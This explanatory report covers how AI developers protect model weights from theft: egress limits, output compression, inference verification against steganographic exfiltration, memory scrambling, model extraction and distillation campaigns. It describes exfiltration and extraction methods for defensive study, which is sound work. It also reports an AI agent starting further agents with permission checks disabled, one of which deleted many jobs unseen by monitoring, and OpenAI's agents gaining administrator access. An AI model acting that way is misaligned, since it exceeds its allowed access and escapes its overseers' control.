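AI developers have been paying more attention to espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Anthropic had recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic also told investors that job applicants using false identities had targeted it and that it expected this to continue.

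The most detailed public account of how a developer protects its weights comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blog, it lists ten controls:

| Control | What it helps to do |
|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Slow the copying of a large file out of the network |
| Two-party approval for access to weights | Stop an insider, or a thief with one stolen account, from acting alone |
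| Binary allowlisting | Let machines run only approved programs |
| Hardware security keys | Make a stolen password useless without a physical device |
| Device authorisation | Shut out computers the company hasn't approved |
| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Keep copies out of unapproved places |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Limit how long a hijacked session lasts |
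| Network segmentation | Prevent an intruder from moving freely between systems |
| Central monitoring with anomaly detection | Spot unusual activity |
| Network source policies | Reject privileged commands from unapproved locations |

The controls span several RAND levels. Hardware security keys first appear at SL2, approval by several people at SL3, and strict lists of approved programs at SL4. Anthropic blacked out caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how completely it applies them.

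Anthropic says these protections should stop criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not extend that claim to sophisticated insiders or to state attackers who combine several zero-days, and it says no leading developer can yet stop such attackers. It expects protecting the weights to get harder because it keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing, and because measures against misuse and distillation make stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

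Two incidents in the August report give some idea of how Anthropic's controls work in practice. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key gave them access to models including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, and the contractors never reached the weights. Because they could work with the model only through an interface, they had no copy of it to take away.

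In the second, less reassuring incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The automated monitoring didn't cover any of the agents, and Anthropic found out only because of the damage, which a careful thief would not have caused. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still misses some employees and some activity on sensitive machines.

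On December 4, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at SL3 or just below it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that neither had fully reached SL3. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems.

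Anthropic's objection has some merit, because several SL3 measures, such as decoys and approval procedures, are hard to check from outside, and a sensible company keeps the details secret. But assessors without access can miss weaknesses as easily as strengths. Few outsiders could have known about the gap in Anthropic's monitoring before the company disclosed it.

The objection also matters mostly for whether Anthropic has reached SL3. By excluding advanced state attacks, Anthropic has effectively accepted that it is not at SL4. It may also fall short of SL3, because RAND's third attacker class includes insiders and Anthropic excludes the sophisticated ones. In July, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to parts of its research systems, which makes it hard to believe that OpenAI is dependably protected against insiders.

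### Whether stronger isolation slows research

One common explanation for this shortfall is that better security would slow the companies' work. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. These changes could slow the development of new models. RAND's experts found measures that affect productivity, collaboration and company culture the most controversial, and their estimates of the costs varied widely.

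The argument is strongest for research at SL4 and SL5. Someone investigating a failed training run may need to inspect the weights, install a new tool and ask a colleague on another team for help. If each step needs approval or a trip to an isolated room, an afternoon's work could take days. The delays also affect safety research, which often requires close access to the weights.

The argument that security slows research is much weaker for models that are already serving customers, because so few people need direct access to their weights. Many SL2 and SL3 measures, including hardware keys, decoys and keeping track of copies, also take little of researchers' time. Copy-resistant interfaces take some work to build, but RAND expects them to ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. A company can also protect some models more than others. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk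 Report* (2026) listed controls against weight theft among the protections for stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 had a less extensive set. Slower research is therefore a reasonable argument against applying SL5 everywhere, but it hardly justifies falling short of SL3.

Waiting is also risky, because some protections must be built into a data centre from the start. In 2025, Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a report on the security of US data centres, warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that developers could end up with dozens of sites that they could not upgrade to the necessary security level. RAND likewise advises a company that needs to move up several security levels within a few years to start on the slowest measures while it is still working through the lower levels.

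## Limiting and checking what leaves the inference servers

The servers that run a model have to stay connected to send out answers, but those answers are tiny compared with the weights. A developer can therefore use an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave a protected network. Even an intruder who has taken over every server behind the cap can't send the weights out faster than it allows. Ryan Greenblatt made a detailed case for this defence in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), and Anthropic now lists egress limits among its protections.

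### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs depends on the size of the weights, how far the thief can compress them, and how fast the data leaks out:

time = size ÷ (compression factor × leak rate)

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (individual weights) and each takes up one byte. The file is then 8 × 10^12 bits. A thief who can send out 1 megabit (a million bits) per second needs 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to send it all. If the thief first shrinks the file 16-fold, the theft takes about 6 days.

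The cap on outgoing data works the same way however the thief got in, so it helps even against zero-days. It can also be simple. Greenblatt suggests splitting the signal in the outgoing fibre-optic cable so that several independent devices can count the data, and choosing a cable that physically can't carry much more than the permitted amount.

### Why a busy service needs a high cap

The developer can't set the cap below the service's own traffic. A language model typically picks each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, so recording one token takes about 17 bits, or roughly two bytes. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out about two terabytes, twice the size of the model in the example. A cap high enough for that traffic would let an attacker copy out the uncompressed model in about 12 hours.

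The largest services operate on roughly this scale. A commenter on the 2026 blog post *text compression can help secure model weights* put OpenAI's API traffic at 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT. Most of those were probably input tokens, which don't have to leave the data centre. If a tenth were output, as the commenter guessed, the API was producing nearly 0.9 trillion tokens a day. A developer can divide the traffic among several data centres, each with a lower cap, but a thief who gets into all of them can take a different part of the weights from each.

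In 2024, Greenblatt expected the ratio of model size to output traffic to favour the defender. He imagined GPT-6 as a 100-terabyte file and estimated that it might generate 2 × 10^14 tokens every six months. His traffic estimate was reasonable, since at the October 2025 rate OpenAI's API would have produced about 1.6 × 10^14 output tokens in six months across all its models. But leading models may be much smaller than he assumed. A commenter cited Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4, which would be 3 terabytes at one byte each. Even on his own numbers, Greenblatt saw only about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to use physical methods, and a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

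A thief can't use all the outbound data the cap allows, because the service would have to stop answering customers and someone would notice. The thief could instead use the spare capacity that the developer leaves for busy periods, or hide stolen data inside answers that look normal. Both methods take longer, which gives the developer more time to detect the theft. The cap therefore mainly prevents thefts that would finish before anyone could react.

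### Compressing the answers

A developer can lower the cap on outgoing data by compressing the answers before they leave. Greenblatt's design has an inner data centre, which holds the valuable model, and an outer one, which deals with users. Both hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could accept. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer, and the inner centre uses fewer bits for tokens to which it gave a higher probability. A token with a predicted chance of one in two takes about 1 bit, while one with a chance of one in 1,000 takes about 10. The outer centre runs the same weaker model to turn the bits back into text.

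In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations. A small general-purpose model reduced the text to 18 percent of its original size, and versions trained on particular topics reduced it to about 10 percent. At that rate, the busy service could lower its cap to a tenth, and the 12-hour theft would take five days. On maths and programming problems, asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly before compression reduced them to between 3 and 4 percent of their original size.

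The same researchers also tried a version of Twenty Questions. A small model drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, and only the large model's ten replies leave the inner centre and count towards the cap. The questions don't have to be sent because the inner centre can run the small model too and generate the same ones. On problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve, this corrected between 7 and 72 percent of the answers, depending on the test.

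Much of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of school maths problems, it corrected 23 percent of its errors with the large model's help and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. The large model was also given the correct solution before it replied, which would not happen in normal use. Ordinary compression is much closer to practical, but both data centres have to compute exactly the same predictions, because small differences between their computers can garble the text.

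### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Thieves can use compression too, and they have more freedom than an engineer who wants a compressed model to run quickly, because they can accept a damaged copy and use time and computing power to repair it later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) measures how much this helps. In its scenario, the thief already controls the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't carry a storage device out of the building. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the data in answers sent to fake customer accounts.

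Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with a reference to the closest match in a shared list of patterns. They then did the same with the remaining error, up to four times. To undo the compression, they rebuilt approximate weights from the list and trained the model further.

They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the model's original training data. The repaired model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent before compression. When the model was compressed to the same size with a leading method designed for fast running, it scored 23.5 percent, no better than guessing.

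Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The reduction is smaller for a developer that already stores each parameter in one byte. In the earlier example, compressing the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter would shrink them about 7-fold, so stealing them at 1 megabit per second would take about 13 days, rather than the 6 days that 16-fold compression would give.

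It's unclear how well the method works on larger models. Compressing Qwen2-7B to about 1.5 bits per parameter lowered its MMLU score from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, and it still lost five points at 3 bits, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues suggest that the larger Llama-3-70B might be compressed 160-fold, but they measured only how closely its compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the compressed model performed.

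They also estimated how much compression would speed up the theft of a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. In their text-only case, the thief has up to 200,000 fake accounts, each account receives ten pages a day, and a tenth of the bits in those pages can carry stolen data. By their formula, the theft would take about 6,000 days with uncompressed weights and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the developer has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent.

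The 32-fold figure is higher than the tests support without a serious loss of ability, and the estimate ignores the extra attention that a bigger operation would attract. The same formula still shows that the type of output matters, since stealing the compressed weights would take less than four days if each account also received one image a day. A developer can reduce this risk by generating images on separate servers, so that the connection from the language model carries only text.

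Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights themselves:

- **Making the weights harder to compress.** They trained a model to have less regular weights, which made compression only 3 to 10 percent more costly.
- **Changing the weights during the theft.** The server regularly transforms the weights in a way that leaves the answers the same, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found that a thief could use standard algebra to put a layer's pieces into a common form, then restore that layer with a little training. Restoring a whole model this way was much harder.
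- **Marking the weights.** They hid a 128-bit label in one layer to record where and when the developer had used that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and the label survived further training.

They favoured the third because it takes few resources and worked well in their tests. But a label can help investigators only after a theft, and they didn't test whether it would survive a thief's attempts to remove it. Heavy compression alters the weights far more than light training does, so it might also damage the label.

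### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

A hijacked server could hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. If a model could equally well write "big" or "large", the server could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice who receives enough answers could piece the weights together. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes flagging text to which a language model assigns low probability. This would catch a server that sends out raw numbers, but a careful thief could evade it by using only probable words.

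A stricter check is to recompute the answer. Language models usually choose among likely tokens at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should be able to work out which token the server ought to have chosen. The check would then detect a hijacked server that picked "big" instead of "large".

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on this idea. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate verification server recomputes a random sample. The server takes the text that the user received and checks each token given the words before it. It doesn't write the answer again from scratch, because one different word would change everything after it. It can check all the tokens at once, which takes several times less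 computation than writing them.

Small hardware differences are the main complication. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. A machine that keeps only three digits gets 100 when it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Graphics chips may add numbers in a different order depending on how many users they are serving, and a tiny change in the total can determine which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses.

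These differences are common enough to matter. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and found that the answers diverged at about 5 percent of the points where they could have diverged, compared with 0.2 percent for a model running on their own machines.

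The verification server therefore has to accept any token that normal rounding could have produced, and a thief can hide data in the choice among those tokens. The number of acceptable tokens at each position limits how much the thief can send there. One token allows no data, two allow 1 bit, four allow 2 bits, and so on. Adding up these amounts across all positions gives a strict upper limit for any method of hiding data, including methods not yet invented.

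Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they limited the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold if the thief could otherwise use all the traffic. In Brown and colleagues' attack, the thief hides at most about 5 bits per word, so the slowdown for someone already writing natural-looking text would be closer to 40-fold.

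*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token in the worst case, where the thief controls every answer. For a service producing a trillion tokens a day, that is 12.5 gigabytes a day. Stealing the one-terabyte model would take 80 days, or less than 12 if the thief could compress it to 1.15 bits per parameter. Verification therefore slows theft considerably, but good compression could cancel much of that delay.

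False alarms are another problem. The verification paper gives the rate at which the system wrongly flags honest tokens as 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. Even at the lower rate, checking a billion tokens would produce 100,000 false alarms, so the company would have to look for patterns across users or machines. Rinberg and colleagues leave it to each company to decide how.

A company could reduce both problems by making its computers behave more predictably. Many systems already give exactly the same results when the hardware, software and number of requests processed together are the same. Those conditions are harder to maintain in a busy service, where the number of requests keeps changing. The company could also use a fixed rule for near ties, such as taking the token that comes first alphabetically.

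The ceiling also holds only if the intruder cannot control the verification server, alter the logs, predict which answers the server will check or choose the seeds. An intruder who could choose the seeds could try one after another until the model happened to write an answer that encoded the next piece of data, and every token would pass verification. The verification server also needs its own egress limit, which can be very tight because the server only has to report results.

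Verification can't stop someone from learning about the model from its genuine answers, since those pass the check by design. It can also find faults, which may help justify using it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues point to a bug at Anthropic that made its models' answers worse for weeks before anyone discovered it.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) addresses a thief who never takes over the server. Many developers rent graphics chips in data centres they don't control. Another customer's machine, a neighbouring chip or a device plugged into the hardware may be able to read the chip's memory or the data travelling to it. Nvidia's confidential computing restricts access to the chip's memory but doesn't encrypt the contents, so it may not stop a thief with physical access to the memory.

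The contents of stolen memory are easy to interpret because software usually stores a model's weights in long unbroken stretches, in the order the model uses them. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters their contents across memory in 2-megabyte pages. It can reshuffle the pages from time to time, and it fills spare capacity on the connection to the chip with meaningless traffic. The server keeps a map of where everything is, so the model runs normally.

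In tests, Jain and colleagues tried to rebuild models from copied memory by rearranging the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. They could rebuild 11 gigabytes in about eight hours with the usual layout, but not even 64 megabytes in that time with CloakLM. Scrambling the memory took 1.5 to 3 seconds and, when done infrequently, caused no measurable delay in the model's answers.

The result against copied memory is less reassuring than it looks. Trying every page order was bound to fail, since 64 megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways. But the weights within each page are still readable, and a thief might instead look for pages that fit together. Jain and colleagues didn't test that attack. The meaningless traffic helps less, since it only lengthened the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes.

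CloakLM also relies on the server being secure, whereas the other two papers assume that the thief controls it. An intruder on the server could read the map and put the pages back in order. A developer would therefore use CloakLM in addition to egress limits and verification.

### Side channels and physical removal

None of the three papers claims to stop side channels. For example, a hijacked server could send the model's real answer but vary the delay between words, with a short pause for 0 and a long one for 1. The verification server would find nothing wrong with the text, and a device that only measures how much data leaves would miss the message. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending answers at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths. Padding uses up some of the bandwidth that compression saved, and a steady pace may make users wait longer.

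The thief may also bypass the inference servers. An engineer's account might have permission to copy the weights to outside storage, or a back-up service might hold an encrypted copy. A thief who has the encrypted copy needs only the key, which is small enough to send out under even a very low cap on outgoing data.

An egress limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage device, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. Greenblatt's design has a data centre with thick walls and a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves. Maintenance staff work in groups of five and watch one another. He accepts that people might still smuggle out a device or drill through a wall, but thinks forcing thieves to use such methods would be a big improvement. A hacker abroad can attack repeatedly over the internet at little personal risk, whereas a physical thief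 has to get into the building and out again.

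## Copying a model by querying it

Even if a developer keeps its weight files safe, the model's answers to customers contain information about the model. Someone who collects enough of these answers can sometimes calculate some of the weights (model extraction) or train an imitation (distillation).

### Solving for the weights of a simple model

For some small models, extraction is school algebra. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of its input by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant called the bias. Logistic regression, a common version, then turns the total into a probability:

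total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

The model has d features (the x's), each with a weight (the w's), and a bias, b. Anyone who sees the score can recover the total by taking the natural logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score). Each query therefore gives one equation. The d weights and the bias are unknown, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them, provided that no query repeats information from the others.

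Suppose a lender's model uses two features, income and debt. An attacker can recover the whole model with three queries. The attacker first enters zero for both features and gets a score of 0.269. The logarithm gives a total of −1, which must be the bias. Next, the attacker enters an income of 1 and no debt. The score of 0.731 gives a total of 1, so the weight on income is 2. Finally, a debt of 1 and no income produces a score of 0.018 and a total of −4, so the weight on debt is −3.

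In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied logistic regression models they had trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The copies gave the same prediction as the originals on every input tested. Small neural networks were harder to copy because their equations can't be solved directly, so a computer has to search for weights that fit. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9 percent of the time.

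The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on the model's size, not on how much data its owner used to train it. A simple model trained on medical records that took years to gather could be copied as quickly as one of the same size trained on data gathered in an afternoon. Owners can make copying harder by returning only the decision, such as "approve" or "reject", without the score. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries when the score was hidden, but they still built copies that matched the originals on more than 99 percent of possible inputs.

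### The last layer of a large language model

No one has published a way to solve for all the weights of a large language model, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a model's last layer can leak through an ordinary API.

Just before choosing a token, a language model has reduced the text so far to a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list, h, is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, W, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary:

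scores = W × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. For example, the smallest LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine the scores of all 32,000 tokens.

In a tiny model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five, for example, every answer is a list of five scores, but each list is a mixture of the same two columns of W. Once an attacker has two lists that aren't multiples of each other, every further list is a combination of them. The lists all lie in a two-dimensional subspace of a five-dimensional space. An attacker who doesn't know the width can find it by collecting answers to many prompts and counting how many of the lists are independent.

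Rounding errors mean that real lists never combine perfectly, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition. This standard calculation splits a table of numbers into independent patterns and measures the strength of each. The strength drops sharply where the real patterns end and the rounding errors begin. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, the drop came at almost exactly 2,048, its true width. The researchers came within one of the listed width for five of the six open models they tried. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

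The same calculation also recovers the last layer, up to a linear transformation. The attacker gets W × G, where W is the layer's weight matrix and G is an unknown h × h matrix. More queries can't reveal G, because a model with weights W × G and hidden states adjusted to match would give identical answers.

Commercial APIs did not return the full list of scores. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a "logit bias" to make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers used the bias to bring different tokens into the top five and reconstructed the full list a few scores at a time. OpenAI gave them permission to attack five of its models and confirmed the widths they found.

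| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing the logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that both use the bias and ask for log-probabilities. The last option makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it, because the researchers could also work out the scores by adjusting the bias until the model's choice of token changed. All of these options also restrict honest customers, some of whom used the bias to control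 a model's output.

The stolen layer is a small part of the model. In the smallest LLaMA model, it would contain about 131 million of the roughly 7 billion parameters, or 2 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. But the width gives a rival a clue to the model's size, which developers often keep secret.

### How distillation differs

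Someone can distill a model without knowing any of its weights. They send many prompts to a strong model, the "teacher", and train a different model, the "student", to give similar answers. The student has its own weights and often a different architecture and size. It learns only what the chosen prompts bring out, so it may become nearly as good as the teacher at programming while remaining much worse at other things.

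Unlike someone who steals the weight files, a distiller needs a fairly capable student model to begin with, and the chips and engineers to train it. The student is unlikely to pick up the teacher's protections against misuse. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation from a leading model could help a student develop dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the transcripts contained little about either subject.

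The teacher's most valuable output is its reasoning, the steps it writes out before its final answer. A student trained on these steps can learn a method rather than just the answer to one problem. Distillers can also have the teacher grade answers and use the grades as rewards in training. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria for this purpose.

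### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

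Anthropic next accused operators linked to Alibaba. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Anthropic said in a letter to two US senators dated June 10 that these operators had held more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger figures and names seven developers.

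| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | No figure; bought transcripts from data vendors | |
| MiniMax | No figure; ran a proxy service through a shell company | |

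Alibaba's June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added. An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help with its own research and engineering.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic found confidential company documents and working passwords among the forwarded material.

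Other US developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the US law and policy journal Just Security. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to the US national security law publication Lawfare. Anthropic's figure for Alibaba is about 1,500 times as high, so "distillation attack" covers operations of very different sizes.

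On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on the campaigns. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory contains no direct evidence that the government ordered or coordinated the campaigns.

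### The dispute over distillation

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. It said they had no factual or legal basis and described distillation as a neutral and widely used technique, eSecurity Planet reported. The ministry is right about the technique, which Anthropic and the US agencies call legitimate. The leading US developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

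The US objects to copying someone else's model without permission and hiding it. This objection is easiest to defend when the distiller used stolen payment cards or another company's API key, since those would be wrong whatever the purpose. It is harder to say what a developer has done wrong if it buys transcripts from a reseller and never deals with Anthropic. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that existing US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

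It is also unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The US agencies called it the "critical core" of the six companies' development strategy. They said DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 was misleading because it left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. In February, Anthropic had made the weaker claim that the Chinese developers' advances depended "in significant part" on what they had extracted from American models. Just Security likewise argued that China's gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone".

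The public evidence better fits the weaker claim that distillation was one cause among several. Counts of exchanges show that the companies wanted Claude's answers, but not how much their models improved as a result. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the disputed transcripts, which only the Chinese developers could do with their own models. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, so the benefit was probably substantial. But a student model still needs extensive training, and Anthropic acknowledges that distillation at this scale requires advanced chips. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it competes with these companies and argues that their reliance on distillation strengthens the case for export controls.

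### Keeping distillers out

The most direct defence is to check who the customers are. Anthropic can require proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as an account operating from China, and it bans those who fail. Distillers get around this by using proxy services known as "transfer stations", which create accounts with false identities or use API keys stolen from customers who have already passed the checks. According to Lawfare, some agents travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for in-person verification.

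These services also have many customers besides AI developers, including students, professors and hobbyists, who may pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Their ordinary requests help hide the distillers' traffic. Their fees also help fund the network, so it would probably survive even if every AI developer stopped using it.

Banning accounts has had limited success. After Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic had found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

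Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make, are also weak against thousands of accounts. The figures in Anthropic's June letter average only about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary customer could easily exceed. At its busiest, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. A limit low enough to stop that might also stop a programmer whose AI agent sends hundreds of requests for a single task. Carlini and colleagues saw the same problem with limits on extraction queries, which an attacker can divide among many accounts.

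A developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts. A request for a carefully reasoned data analysis looks innocent until hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of slight variations of it. The DeepSeek accounts that Anthropic found in February had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic traced some of them to specific researchers. It also caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

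But a large company may also send huge numbers of similar requests for ordinary business, so a detector can flag honest customers. Anthropic hasn't published how often its detectors make that mistake or how many distillers they miss. Anthropic announced its detection system in February, and the largest campaign it has measured, Alibaba's, came later. The system clearly helps Anthropic identify who is behind a campaign, but there is much less evidence that it stops them before they have collected what they need.

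The US agencies want AI developers, cloud providers and resellers to share what they find, because each sees only part of a campaign. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not say who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have. Sharing matters because distillers can switch to copying another model. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when Fable's safeguards interfered, and turned to an older Claude model and another US developer's best model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

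### Making the answers harder to learn from

Some distillers will always gain access, so developers also try to make a model's answers less useful as training material. Many no longer show the model's full reasoning. Customers receive the final answer and perhaps a short summary of the reasoning, which is usually enough to follow the answer but contains fewer of the steps that a student model could learn from.

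With Fable 5, Anthropic also protects the short passages the model writes between actions during a long task, such as what it has just found and what it will try next. A smaller Claude model replaces passages of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases. To measure the effect of both protections, Anthropic trained base models on transcripts from its live service and tested how much they improved. ai.rud.is reports that the protections clearly reduced the improvement in programming and hacking, but that results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the protections as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to bypass them.

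In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested a way to copy a model's reasoning ability when only summaries of its reasoning are visible. They summarized the full reasoning of an open model and trained a second model to expand the summaries into detailed reasoning. They then used that model to write detailed reasoning for the answers and summaries of GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that hides its full reasoning. The invented reasoning didn't have to match the hidden original, as long as a student model could learn from it.

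Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 52.4 percent on a set of maths problems after training on the reconstructed reasoning, compared with 16.4 percent after training on only GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. This gap probably overstates the benefit of the reconstructed reasoning, because training on poor material can make a model worse. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 71.2 to 61.0 percent on the same problems after training on bare answers.

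A test on harder science and maths questions is more convincing. Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.6 percent when trained on reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini, and 19.7 percent when trained on reasoning from the weak open model that the researchers used to build their tool. The gap suggests that GPT-5.4 mini's visible output still contained a lot that a student model could learn from. Both student models were small, so it's unclear how much a developer of leading models would gain from the same method.

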